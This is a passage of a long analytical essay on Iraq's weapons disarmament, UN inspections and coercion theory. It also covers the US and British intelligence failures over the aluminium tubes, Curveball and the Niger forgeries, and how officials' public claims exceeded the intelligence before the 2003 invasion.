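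Fear for Saddam's safety fits the timing of the fights over presidential sites, which came after 1995, when large-scale concealment of the old programmes had ended. It also helps to explain why Iraq could never give a convincing account of the secret destruction. The security services had carried out much of it, and Braut-Hegghammer found that the government refused to implicate them in any declaration. This fear explains the final break in 1998 less well, because Iraq also ended cooperation at ordinary factories, where inspectors could have learned little about his guards.

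### Punishment with no way out

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that Iraq broke off cooperation because its leaders had stopped believing that it would bring relief. He attributes this to the assurance dilemma, the tension between making a threat credible and promising to spare a target that complies. A threat works only if the target believes that it can avoid punishment by complying. If the coercer masses troops or passes a law naming the target as an enemy, the target will take the threat more seriously, but it may also decide that the punishment is coming whatever it does.

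Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may have other demands that it will enforce with the same punishment, other states may go on punishing the target after the coercer is satisfied, and a concession may reveal an offence that nobody knew about. Iraq faced all three. The third is the cheater's dilemma, seen as a failure of the coercer's strategy as well as a problem for the cheater.

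Threats by powerful states often fail. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36 per cent of cases. These figures are good evidence that strength is not enough to make a threat succeed, but weaker evidence that poor assurance is to blame, because governments tend to openly threaten opponents who have already shown that they will resist.

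The case of Iraq allows a closer test. *Sanctions with Inspectors* rates how the threats and assurances looked to Saddam's government in each period.

| Period | Did Iraq concede? | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of assurance | What Iraq did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes | High | High | High | Admitted inspectors and destroyed its stocks |
| 1991–93 | Yes | High | High | Medium | Admitted what inspectors could prove; accepted long-term monitoring |
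| 1994 | No | High | High | Low | Moved troops towards Kuwait |
| 1995 | Yes | High | Medium | Medium | Admitted its biological programme and handed over documents |
| 1996–98 | No | High | Medium | Low | Resisted and then ended inspections |
| 2002 | Yes | Higher | High | Low | Readmitted inspectors |
| 2003 | No | Higher | Higher | Lower | Saddam refused to leave the country |

Until 2002 the threat was always credible, so its credibility cannot explain why Iraq gave way in some years and not in others. The assurance ratings match Iraq's behaviour, but Pauly assigned them himself, knowing what Iraq had done. This matters for evidence such as the recording of August 1991, in which Saddam told his advisers that once an enemy has decided to hurt you, it is a mistake to think you can reduce the harm by behaving differently. Taken literally, this means he already had no faith in any assurance,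 yet Iraq made concessions for two more years. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted as an infringement of its sovereignty, hoping, according to the CIA, that the Council would lift sanctions at once. Saddam may have been venting his anger in 1991 while still hoping for relief.

After a disappointing UNSCOM report in September 1994, Saddam moved divisions towards Kuwait, meaning to withdraw them in exchange for an end to sanctions. He hoped to exploit a split between France and Russia, which wanted to reward partial compliance, and the United States and Britain, which insisted on complete disarmament. The Americans kept the sanctions in place and he backed down. Ekéus told Britain's official Iraq Inquiry that in 1995 Aziz had asked him to offer Anthony Lake, the American national security adviser, information about terrorist networks in return for flexibility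 over sanctions. Lake declined.

The evidence for Pauly's account is strongest from 1997 onward, because American officials openly ruled out the bargain. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. Ekéus later said that lifting the sanctions would have been politically impossible for any American leadership. Braut-Hegghammer treats Albright's statement as the final blow, and was surprised at how long the Iraqis had kept hoping that a little more compliance would be enough.

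The Iraqis misread the inspectors in turn. After the invasion, a former American inspector asked captured scientists about old discrepancies in the weapons accounts. This surprised the scientists, who had assumed that such questions were a ruse to serve American policy.

These explanations are largely compatible. In 1991 Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most, and he had several reasons to make a false declaration: he wanted to keep the means of rebuilding, feared punishment for what he had hidden, and hoped for quick sanctions relief. The cheater's dilemma best explains the years 1992 to 1995, since the documents show Iraqi leaders weighing that choice. A deliberate bluff is the worst explanation of those years, because the leaders were arguing over how to stop the UN suspecting that they still had a biological programme. From 1996 to 1998, fear for Saddam's safety explains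 which sites Iraq closed to inspectors, and the loss of any hope of sanctions relief explains why it accepted the penalty.

Evidence from the years without inspectors is harder to interpret. Some Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons projects, but officials refused, saying these would violate UN resolutions. Saddam and others also asked several times whether Iraq had any active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they were worried about scientists they could not control, but acknowledges that they may have been interested in such programmes. Both the refusals and the questions are consistent with a wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons.

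### The declaration of December 2002

In early 2002, as American and British accusations mounted, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers. They decided against it, recording concerns that publication might break Iraq's obligations under non-proliferation treaties, expose the foreign companies that had supplied the programmes, and reveal military details of its missiles. Braut-Hegghammer found no official who objected that publication would expose a current programme. If Iraq had been deliberately creating doubt about its weapons, one might also expect somebody to have argued that the doubt was useful.

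In November 2002, Resolution 1441 required Iraq to accept more intrusive inspections, as the National Security Archive notes, and to produce a new declaration within weeks, covering its past programmes and everything it had done since 1998. On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, in which it described the old programmes again and maintained that it had started no new ones.

Iraq had no weapons to surrender, and anything it put in the declaration could be used against it. If it repeated its earlier account, its accusers would say that it was still hiding something. If it admitted to further deceptions, it would strengthen the case for war, as Braut-Hegghammer argues. Its officials were so anxious about dual-use work, meaning activities with both civilian and military purposes, that they removed some historical details that Iraq had declared years earlier. These omissions made the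 declaration look incomplete.

Baghdad ordered staff at the inspection sites to admit inspectors even when no Iraqi escort was present, and told them never to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas, but its officials did not want to leave any phrase or equipment that someone could cite as a violation. Outsiders mistook this caution for an attempt to remove evidence.

Iraq could still have offered some proof. Early in 2003 al-Sa'adi proposed several ways of settling the remaining questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991. Blix thought that they could have worked within months, perhaps weeks. They would not have accounted for every item, which was no longer technically possible, but they could have resolved the substance of those questions. Iraqi officials at first thought the American and British claims about aluminium tubes, magnets and uranium imports too absurd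 to answer, and investigated them only when the IAEA raised them. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq did nearly all it could, though it might have been less cautious about disclosing dual-use information. A fuller declaration would have denied its accusers an easy charge, even if it could not have proved that the weapons were gone.

Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors in 2002, though he adds that Iraq had no programme left to give up. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests how the theory could explain the inspectors' return. Russia and France had told Saddam that they would block any American proposal for UN military action, and he may have expected the Security Council to promise to end sanctions if the inspectors found nothing by a fixed date. If so, he was relying on Russian and French assurances that did not bind the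 United States.

By February 2003 Saddam's officials no longer believed that compliance would save them. At a dinner in Baghdad, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, who now headed the IAEA, urged the Iraqis to be more forthcoming about their past nuclear work. Amin told Blix that war was coming and that nothing either side did would stop it. Al-Sa'adi, who was still sending the inspectors proposals, nodded.

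## How the intelligence estimate went wrong

*Case Study*, a report by a presidential commission, did not blame American analysts for suspecting Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for old stocks, so it was reasonable to suppose that he still had some weapons and wanted more. The report's main criticism was that this hypothesis hardened into a presumption, and analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Iraq struggled to prove this, and when analysts did receive such evidence, they often put it down to Iraqi deception.

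The Security Council and the United States had both placed the burden of proof on Iraq, so Iraq would bear the consequences if the question of its weapons stayed unresolved. But an intelligence agency has to estimate what is true, and a government's failure to prove its innocence is only one piece of evidence. The commission thought the agencies had confused the burden of proof with the task of estimating whether Iraq had the weapons.

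The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. They were unlikely to find one, because after 1998 the CIA had no agents of its own in Iraq reporting on the weapons programmes. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation.

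### The surprise of 1991

Before the Gulf War, the agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme because they detected no formal, coordinated effort and took this as a sign that there was little to find. After the war they were wary of making the same inference, and the 1990s reinforced the lesson. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, observes that people who assumed Iraq had more than it declared were rarely proved wrong in those years. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the American government, thinks the agencies overlearned the lesson. They guarded so hard against missing another real programme that they made the opposite mistake, a *false positive*, which means believing in a danger that is absent (Jervis 2010, *Why Intelligence Fails*).

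For most of the 1990s, the agencies' estimates of Iraq's nuclear programme were cautious. In October 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough bomb fuel, but said they did not know whether that period had begun. In December 2000, two years after the inspectors left, they still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart the programme. By then they were short of information, and one senior policymaker told the commission that they were "running on fumes".

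In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. The senior intelligence officer for the Middle East said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea even as a "red team" exercise, in which analysts argue against the accepted view. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, said analysts worried during 2002 that they might be facing another surprise like that of 1991.

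### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, which gave the agencies samples to examine. The tubes might have been meant for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. They might also have been casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

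The CIA decided the tubes were for centrifuges. It relied partly on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were badly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department.

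There was strong evidence that the tubes were for rockets, and much of it was available. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that the Nasser 81 used this alloy, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the old ones, including wall thickness. The Energy Department circulated those dimensions in August 2001. But the Army centre's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not known them, and in September 2002 the centre judged that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. That same month a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

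The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to assess the tubes as centrifuge parts, and its scientists found that they could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make fuel for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb in secret had ever run so many machines. Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many CIA and defence analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way.

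The best argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was that Iraq had demanded very precise manufacturing. Even the Energy Department thought the precision excessive for rockets. But Iraq had set stricter requirements for its earlier centrifuges, and making rotors from the tubes would have taken so much reworking that the precision would have been wasted. After the war, Iraqis in the rocket programme told the Iraq Survey Group that its engineers had tightened the specifications because the rockets were inaccurate, their superior wanted quick results and they feared being blamed. Nobody in Washington could have known those reasons, but the tubes' dimensions matched the rockets' regardless.

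The price was even weaker evidence. The agencies cited Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for tubes that didn't have to meet the strict requirements.

Iraq said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA and the Army centre called this a "cover story" and treated it as further evidence of guilt. If Iraq had said nothing, analysts could have taken its silence as concealment. The commission concluded that no fact could have disproved the centrifuge theory in the form its supporters held.

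Most agencies in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau dissented about the tubes. But the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, citing its purchases of other equipment, its treatment of nuclear scientists and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. So only the State Department's bureau dissented from the main conclusion, although the two bodies best placed to judge centrifuges, the Energy Department and the IAEA, both rejected the chief evidence for it. The Energy Department's analyst denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

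Jervis blames the CIA's stubbornness partly on haste. The CIA's lead analyst had worked in the enrichment industry and decided at once that the tubes were for centrifuges. His superiors passed his conclusion on to policymakers, including in the President's Daily Brief, before other agencies had examined the tubes. It was then hard to withdraw. An interagency group existed to settle such disputes but never ruled on this one. George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, apparently did not know about the dispute until the agencies were writing the estimate.

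### Curveball and the mobile plants

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. American officials code-named him Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Department, which circulated almost a hundred reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq had begun the mobile programme in 1995 to evade inspectors and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers.

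The Germans would not let the Americans interview him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service did not try to vet him because it considered itself only a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe what he said. Analysts found his account detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already thought. Its technical soundness showed that such plants could work, but was not evidence that he had seen one. CIA operations officers later pointed out that he could have taken some of his knowledge from published sources.

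The warnings began early, and the CIA's weapons analysts received most of them before the estimate:

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official who met Curveball found him apparently hung over, and fluent in English although the Germans had said he spoke none. | CIA operations officers and weapons analysts |
| Early 2001 | The Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. | The same |
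| 2001 | Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. | Weapons analysts |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service reported inconsistencies and behaviour typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his account. | The same |
| Late September or early October 2002 | Over lunch, a German intelligence officer told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that his service would deny this if asked. | The division chief, who says he passed it on |

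The wall should have been the hardest evidence to explain away, because it cast doubt on the man's story rather than his character. Analysts dismissed it, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool American satellites.

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". The three sources besides Curveball had each supplied a single report. One of them had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The Defense Department declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, which was back in use by July. The agencies described Curveball as "credible", meaning that his account was technically plausible. A reader outside the agencies would naturally have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

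The dispute over Curveball came into the open at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. An operations manager argued that nobody had properly checked him and that his information had improved suspiciously over time, then stopped once he had permission to stay in Germany. The leading biological weapons analyst answered that his reports were detailed, accurate and corroborated. The analyst prevailed, and an official's summary of the meeting played down the doubts. The division chief says he later warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, and mentioned problems to Tenet the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations. McLaughlin does not remember such a warning, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

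After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995 and that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had invented the story to win asylum and found no evidence that the exile group had told him to do so.

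Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected judgements about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. The reports pushed them back, because they reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission called this kind of error *layering*, which means building one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first.

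Analysts based their estimate of a chemical stockpile of up to 500 tons mainly on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its production capacity. They thought Iraq had added much of it in the past year because satellite pictures seemed to show more lorries moving chemical munitions around ammunition depots. But satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures. After the war the US government's imagery agency concluded that the lorries were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

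### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. One gave what it called the verbatim text of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for 500 tons of yellowcake, a form of processed uranium ore. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract and would have known if one existed. But he also recalled a 1999 meeting with Iraqis who wanted to expand trade, which he took to mean uranium. Wilson's trip therefore produced evidence against the agreement, but people who suspected that Iraq was interested in Niger's uranium could also cite it.

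An Italian journalist handed copies of the documents to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, several days after the agencies issued the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them and warned the other agencies that month. The embassy also showed the papers to CIA officers, who did not keep copies or send them to headquarters. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for several months. In January 2003 they were still telling the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, without mentioning the doubts. Bush used the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January, attributing it to the British.

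When the IAEA received copies of the documents, it recognised them at once as forgeries. The letterhead was faulty, officials had the wrong titles, and one document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA agreed when it finally examined the documents, and recalled its three reports in early April, after the war had begun.

The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger contributed much less to the estimate than the tubes or Curveball did. The agencies left it out of their key judgements, and only the Energy Department gave it real weight. It is a plainer case of neglect than the other two, since the claim was easy to test and the doubts were on record. British intelligence maintained that it had other grounds for believing that Iraq had sought African uranium, and apparently still believed this more than a decade later (Jervis 2017, *The mother of all post-mortems*).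 It has never published those grounds.

### What an empty search should do to a belief

In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA explained why nobody had found the mobile plants by saying that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". If the plants existed, they must have been well hidden, but failing to find them cannot make it more likely that they exist.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a country has weapons. Each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding weapons that exist, and the searches are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. If there are no weapons, every search comes up empty. If there are, a search comes up empty 70 per cent of the time, and five searches in a row do so with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula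 for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the analyst's belief after five empty searches should be

(0.8 × 0.17) ÷ (0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.40.

An analyst who is 80 per cent sure that the weapons exist, and who gives each search a 30 per cent chance of finding them if they do, should be about 10 per cent sure after ten empty searches. An analyst who explains every empty search as successful concealment in effect assumes that the searches could never have found anything. An empty search is then certain whether or not the weapons exist, so the analyst stays 80 per cent sure however many searches fail.

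A more reasonable position lies between these two. Some governments hide things very well, and a method that defeats one search may defeat them all, so the searches may not be independent. Suppose the analyst thinks that, if the weapons exist, there is an even chance that they are hidden too well for any search to find, and an even chance that each search has the usual 30 per cent chance of success.

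| Empty searches | Belief if each search has a 30% chance | Belief if perfect concealment is as likely as not | Belief if concealment is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 80% |

In the middle case, the estimated probability that Iraq had weapons never falls below two thirds, however many searches fail. A careful analyst could therefore have remained fairly confident after years of finding nothing. But that confidence depends on the estimate of Iraq's skill at hiding weapons, which should also be open to evidence. Jervis faults the American and British agencies for treating concealment as a fact when they had not recently exposed a series of Iraqi deceptions that would support it.

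The record of the 1990s suggested that Iraq was good at hiding weapons programmes, even from competent inspectors, but did not always succeed. Inspectors exposed the nuclear programme within months. They took four years to get Iraq to admit to a biological one, which turned out to be much larger than American agencies had estimated.

### Could better analysis have reached the opposite conclusion?

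The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004, before the presidential commission. It found that many of the estimate's conclusions were "not supported by the intelligence", and blamed layering and *groupthink*. Jervis objects to the term groupthink, which in psychology refers to small, close-knit groups whose members suppress doubts to keep the group's approval. Many people in large, changing groups worked on Iraq, and they argued bitterly about the tubes. Most of them shared an assumption about Saddam, but people can share an assumption without wanting to please one another.

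Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led Britain's inquiry into its intelligence agencies that same year. His committee thought it odd that the agencies showed so little interest in reassessing their views after UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing. Britain had relied on five human sources, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes.

The official American inquiries found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Rovner (2012), a scholar of intelligence and policy, disagrees, as do Cirincione and colleagues. But suspicion of Iraq predated the Bush administration. Kenneth Pollack, who served on President Clinton's National Security Council, recalls that the intelligence agencies had also convinced the Clinton administration that Saddam had restarted his programmes after 1998 (Pollack, *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*).

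Jervis argues that analysts reached the wrong conclusion because it was the plausible one. Saddam had built such weapons before, had money and skilled staff, and kept obstructing inspectors for no obvious reason except to hide them. Such beliefs determined how people read each new report. The State Department's bureau doubted the Niger story because it thought Iraq would not risk a purchase that was bound to be discovered, and Jervis does not think it read the evidence more carefully than others did. He adds that if the Americans had intercepted orders in Canada to remove all traces of forbidden weapons, they would rightly have interpreted them quite differently from similar orders in Iraq.

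He therefore argues that better methods would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their view. They should have admitted how little direct evidence they had and how much they were inferring from Saddam's past, but even then they "would and should have judged" that he seemed to be pursuing all kinds of WMD and probably already had some. Nobody before the war, including its opponents and analysts in Arab countries, proposed an account of Saddam's behaviour close to the one historians now accept. The commission partly agrees. It thought the failure to conclude that Saddam had disarmed was understandable, and that more imagination would probably not have produced the right answer, but it complained that nobody had considered that he might have disarmed.

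Jervis is right that people judge a method too much by its result. In 2017 he wrote that if Iraq had turned out to have active programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies were overconfident or had exaggerated their sources. But his argument about Iraq can be tested by removing the bad evidence and seeing what the agencies would have had left, which differs from one weapon to another.

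For nuclear weapons, the argument fails. The agencies already knew Saddam's history in December 2000, when they saw no major steps towards restarting the programme. The tubes were the main reason they changed their minds. The other evidence was thin. They misidentified the scientists at a planned magnet factory as centrifuge specialists, and their sources linked the magnets to missiles. Without the tubes, the natural course was to repeat the judgement of 2000, perhaps with a warning about Iraq's purchases, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did almost exactly that. Cirincione and colleagues also say that the state of the nuclear programme was "largely knowable at the time".

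*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, a chapter on the nuclear inspectors, strengthens this objection. It argues that the IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear capability by 1992, and that American agencies concentrated on the small part of the programme that remained unexplained. The chapter also says that Jervis's book never mentions the inspectors. This is unfair, as he discusses UNSCOM, but the IAEA's success in the 1990s plays little part in his argument. That success should have lowered anyone's estimate of how much Iraq had left to restart.

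The argument is stronger for biological weapons. In 1999, before Curveball's reports had much influence, the agencies judged that Iraq was probably continuing work to develop and produce biological agents. Iraq had hidden a whole biological programme until 1995, and such work needs little space and uses equipment that also has civilian uses. Without Curveball, a careful analyst would not have described mobile plants or expressed high confidence, but would probably still have suspected a programme.

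Jervis is right about Iraq's old stocks of chemical weapons but wrong about new production. Iraq had never documented what it destroyed, so some forgotten or hidden shells were likely, and searchers later found a few. But Cirincione and colleagues note that UNSCOM had found Iraq's nerve agents losing most of their strength as early as 1991, and that war, inspections and sanctions had effectively destroyed its large-scale production. The chemical analysts were already moving towards a modest estimate when Curveball's reports stopped them. With better analysis, they might well have concluded that Iraq had some old munitions and the means to restart production, which is far less than hundreds of tons of mostly new agent.

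Jervis also notes that every national intelligence service, including those of countries opposed to the war, believed that Iraq had active programmes. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they had reached their views separately, but the commission found that they had shared a great deal of information without naming their sources. Several services could therefore unknowingly rely on the same informant and appear to confirm one another. The services could judge the physical evidence on the tubes for themselves, and there the British were more cautious than the American majority and the Australians kept changing their minds.

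His defence is also weaker for March 2003 than for October 2002. By March the inspectors had been back for almost four months, and the agencies could have revised their estimates in light of what the inspectors had failed to find. Jervis is puzzled that the agencies did not. He suspects that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers had realised that war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped examining the evidence very carefully.

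## Public claims, inspectors' findings and the decision to invade

On 26 August 2002, five weeks before the agencies finished their estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney told a convention of war veterans that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction". According to the White House's *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002), he said analysts had told him before the Gulf War that Iraq was at least five years from a bomb, when it was perhaps one year away. He warned that sending inspectors back would bring "false comfort". He also claimed to know, partly from Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, that Iraq had resumed its nuclear work. But Kamil had defected in 1995, three years before most agencies thought the work had restarted, and had told his interviewers that he had ordered the weapons destroyed.

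In September, senators on the intelligence committee asked the agencies for a joint estimate, as *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report, recounts. The White House had not asked for one, and the agencies had never before written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech he gave as the committee's chairman, Rockefeller (2008) complained that senators received the estimate only three days before they expected to vote on the war.

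### How the caveats disappeared

The CIA released a public version of the estimate about a week before that vote. *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Mathews and Miller, 2004) compares it with the parts of the secret text that the government later declassified. The CIA had deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned a judgement that Iraq had some biological agents into a statement of fact. It had also removed the list of confidence levels and the dissents by the Energy Department, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Air Force, usually writing "most analysts" instead. Some cuts made the public paper milder, such as the omission of a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents, but the editing made the agencies look more certain and more united than they were.

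The CIA left a judgment that bore directly on whether to invade out of its public paper. In the secret estimate, the agencies thought that Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because they would give Washington a stronger case for war. He would probably attempt such attacks if he feared an imminent assault on his regime. By the agencies' account, an invasion was the event most likely to provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. The CIA also added to the public paper that Iraq could use biological agents against the American homeland.

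The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), which the White House declassified in July 2003, can be set beside what senior officials told the public.

| Subject | What officials said | What the agencies wrote in October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | Cheney, August 2002: "there is no doubt" that Saddam has them. | High confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." |
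| Chemical stockpile | Secretary of State Colin Powell, February 2003: "Our conservative estimate" is 100 to 500 tons. | "Little specific information" on the stockpile; "probably" at least 100 tons and "possibly" as much as 500. |
| Nuclear weapons | President Bush, October 2002: final proof could come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". | No weapon and not enough material for one. Without material from abroad, probably none until 2007 to 2009. |
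| Terrorists | Cheney, August 2002: dictators with such weapons "are prepared to share them with terrorists". | Saddam might help al-Qaeda if "sufficiently desperate"; low confidence in any judgement about this. |

Cheney's claim about existing weapons was the closest to the estimate, since the agencies were nearly as sure as he was. Powell used the agencies' figures but called them conservative, which suggested that the real total might be higher. The agencies had treated 500 tons as the upper end of a guess. The gap between the public claims and the intelligence was widest on nuclear weapons and terrorism, the two subjects that made Iraq seem dangerous to Americans at home. Senator Wyden's office objected in *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* that anyone who heard Bush's words would infer that Iraq had nuclear weapons or soon would.

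The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) compared five major speeches with the intelligence available at the time. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* summarises its sixteen conclusions. The intelligence supported many of the general claims about weapons, though officials had often expressed more certainty than the agencies. It did not support a claim that Iraq had underground weapons facilities too deep for conventional bombs, and it contradicted statements that Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Republicans in the minority complained that the committee had not let the officials respond and had refused to examine similar statements from the Clinton administration. Their complaint about fairness had some merit, but it does not affect the comparison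 between the speeches and the intelligence.

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Fourteen years later, Sir John Chilcot, who chaired Britain's official inquiry into the war, said that Blair and the dossier had presented the judgements about Iraq "with a certainty that was not justified" (Chilcot 2016, *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*). He thought the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's joint assessments, should have told Blair that the intelligence did not put the matter beyond doubt. The committee had also judged that Iraq could not develop a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective. David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that the inquiry distinguished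 between what Blair believed and what the committee had concluded, but did not question Blair's belief (reproduced on opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn's website under *My statement on Sir John Chilcot's report*).

Intelligence officials in both countries share the blame for the lost caveats. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified in 2004 that he had spoken up whenever he thought somebody was misconstruing intelligence. Mathews and Miller replied that Tenet appeared to have misconstrued it himself in the public version of the estimate.

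Newspapers made the claims look better supported than they were. On 8 September 2002 *The New York Times*, relying on unnamed officials, reported on its front page that Iraq had sought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Cheney cited the story on television that morning, and the public could easily have taken the administration and the newspaper for two separate sources. In May 2004 the newspaper's editors conceded that some of its coverage had lacked rigour and relied too much on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown. That August the executive editor of *The Washington Post* said that keeping so many sceptical stories off the front page had been a mistake. Later that year *The New York Times*' *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* reported that senior officials had privately worried that the nuclear case was weak while sounding certain in public.

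### Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. "Every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources," he said, according to the White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). He described mobile biological plants from the account of an "eye witness", the man code-named Curveball, and said Iraq had at least seven of them. The agencies themselves had stated in the estimate that the plants existed, so Powell had not removed a caveat. He acknowledged the dispute about the tubes but said that "most U.S. experts" thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. This was misleading because the government's centrifuge specialists, at the Energy Department, thought otherwise.

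Powell also played three intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. In one, a commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared in the wireless instructions. Powell took this as an attempt to hide weapons. But Iraq had no nerve gas, and Baghdad had told its staff never to mention it, so the recording fits that order just as well. In another, an officer was told that inspectors were looking for forbidden ammunition and that he should clear out the scrap and abandoned areas. Inspectors had found twelve empty chemical warheads two weeks earlier, and Iraq had promised to search for more, as Powell told the Council. The order could have been part of that search. The officer was also told to destroy the message afterwards, which looks like concealment but doesn't show what Iraq was concealing.

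The satellite pictures again raised the problem of how to interpret a search that finds nothing. Powell showed bunkers at Taji where, he said, guards and a decontamination vehicle were sure signs of chemical weapons. Inspectors visited on 22 December and found nothing. Powell told the Council that Iraq had emptied the bunkers, and suggested it had been warned of the visit. He did not mention the possibility that the bunkers had never held chemical weapons, which would have been a reason to doubt the signs he was using to identify other sites.

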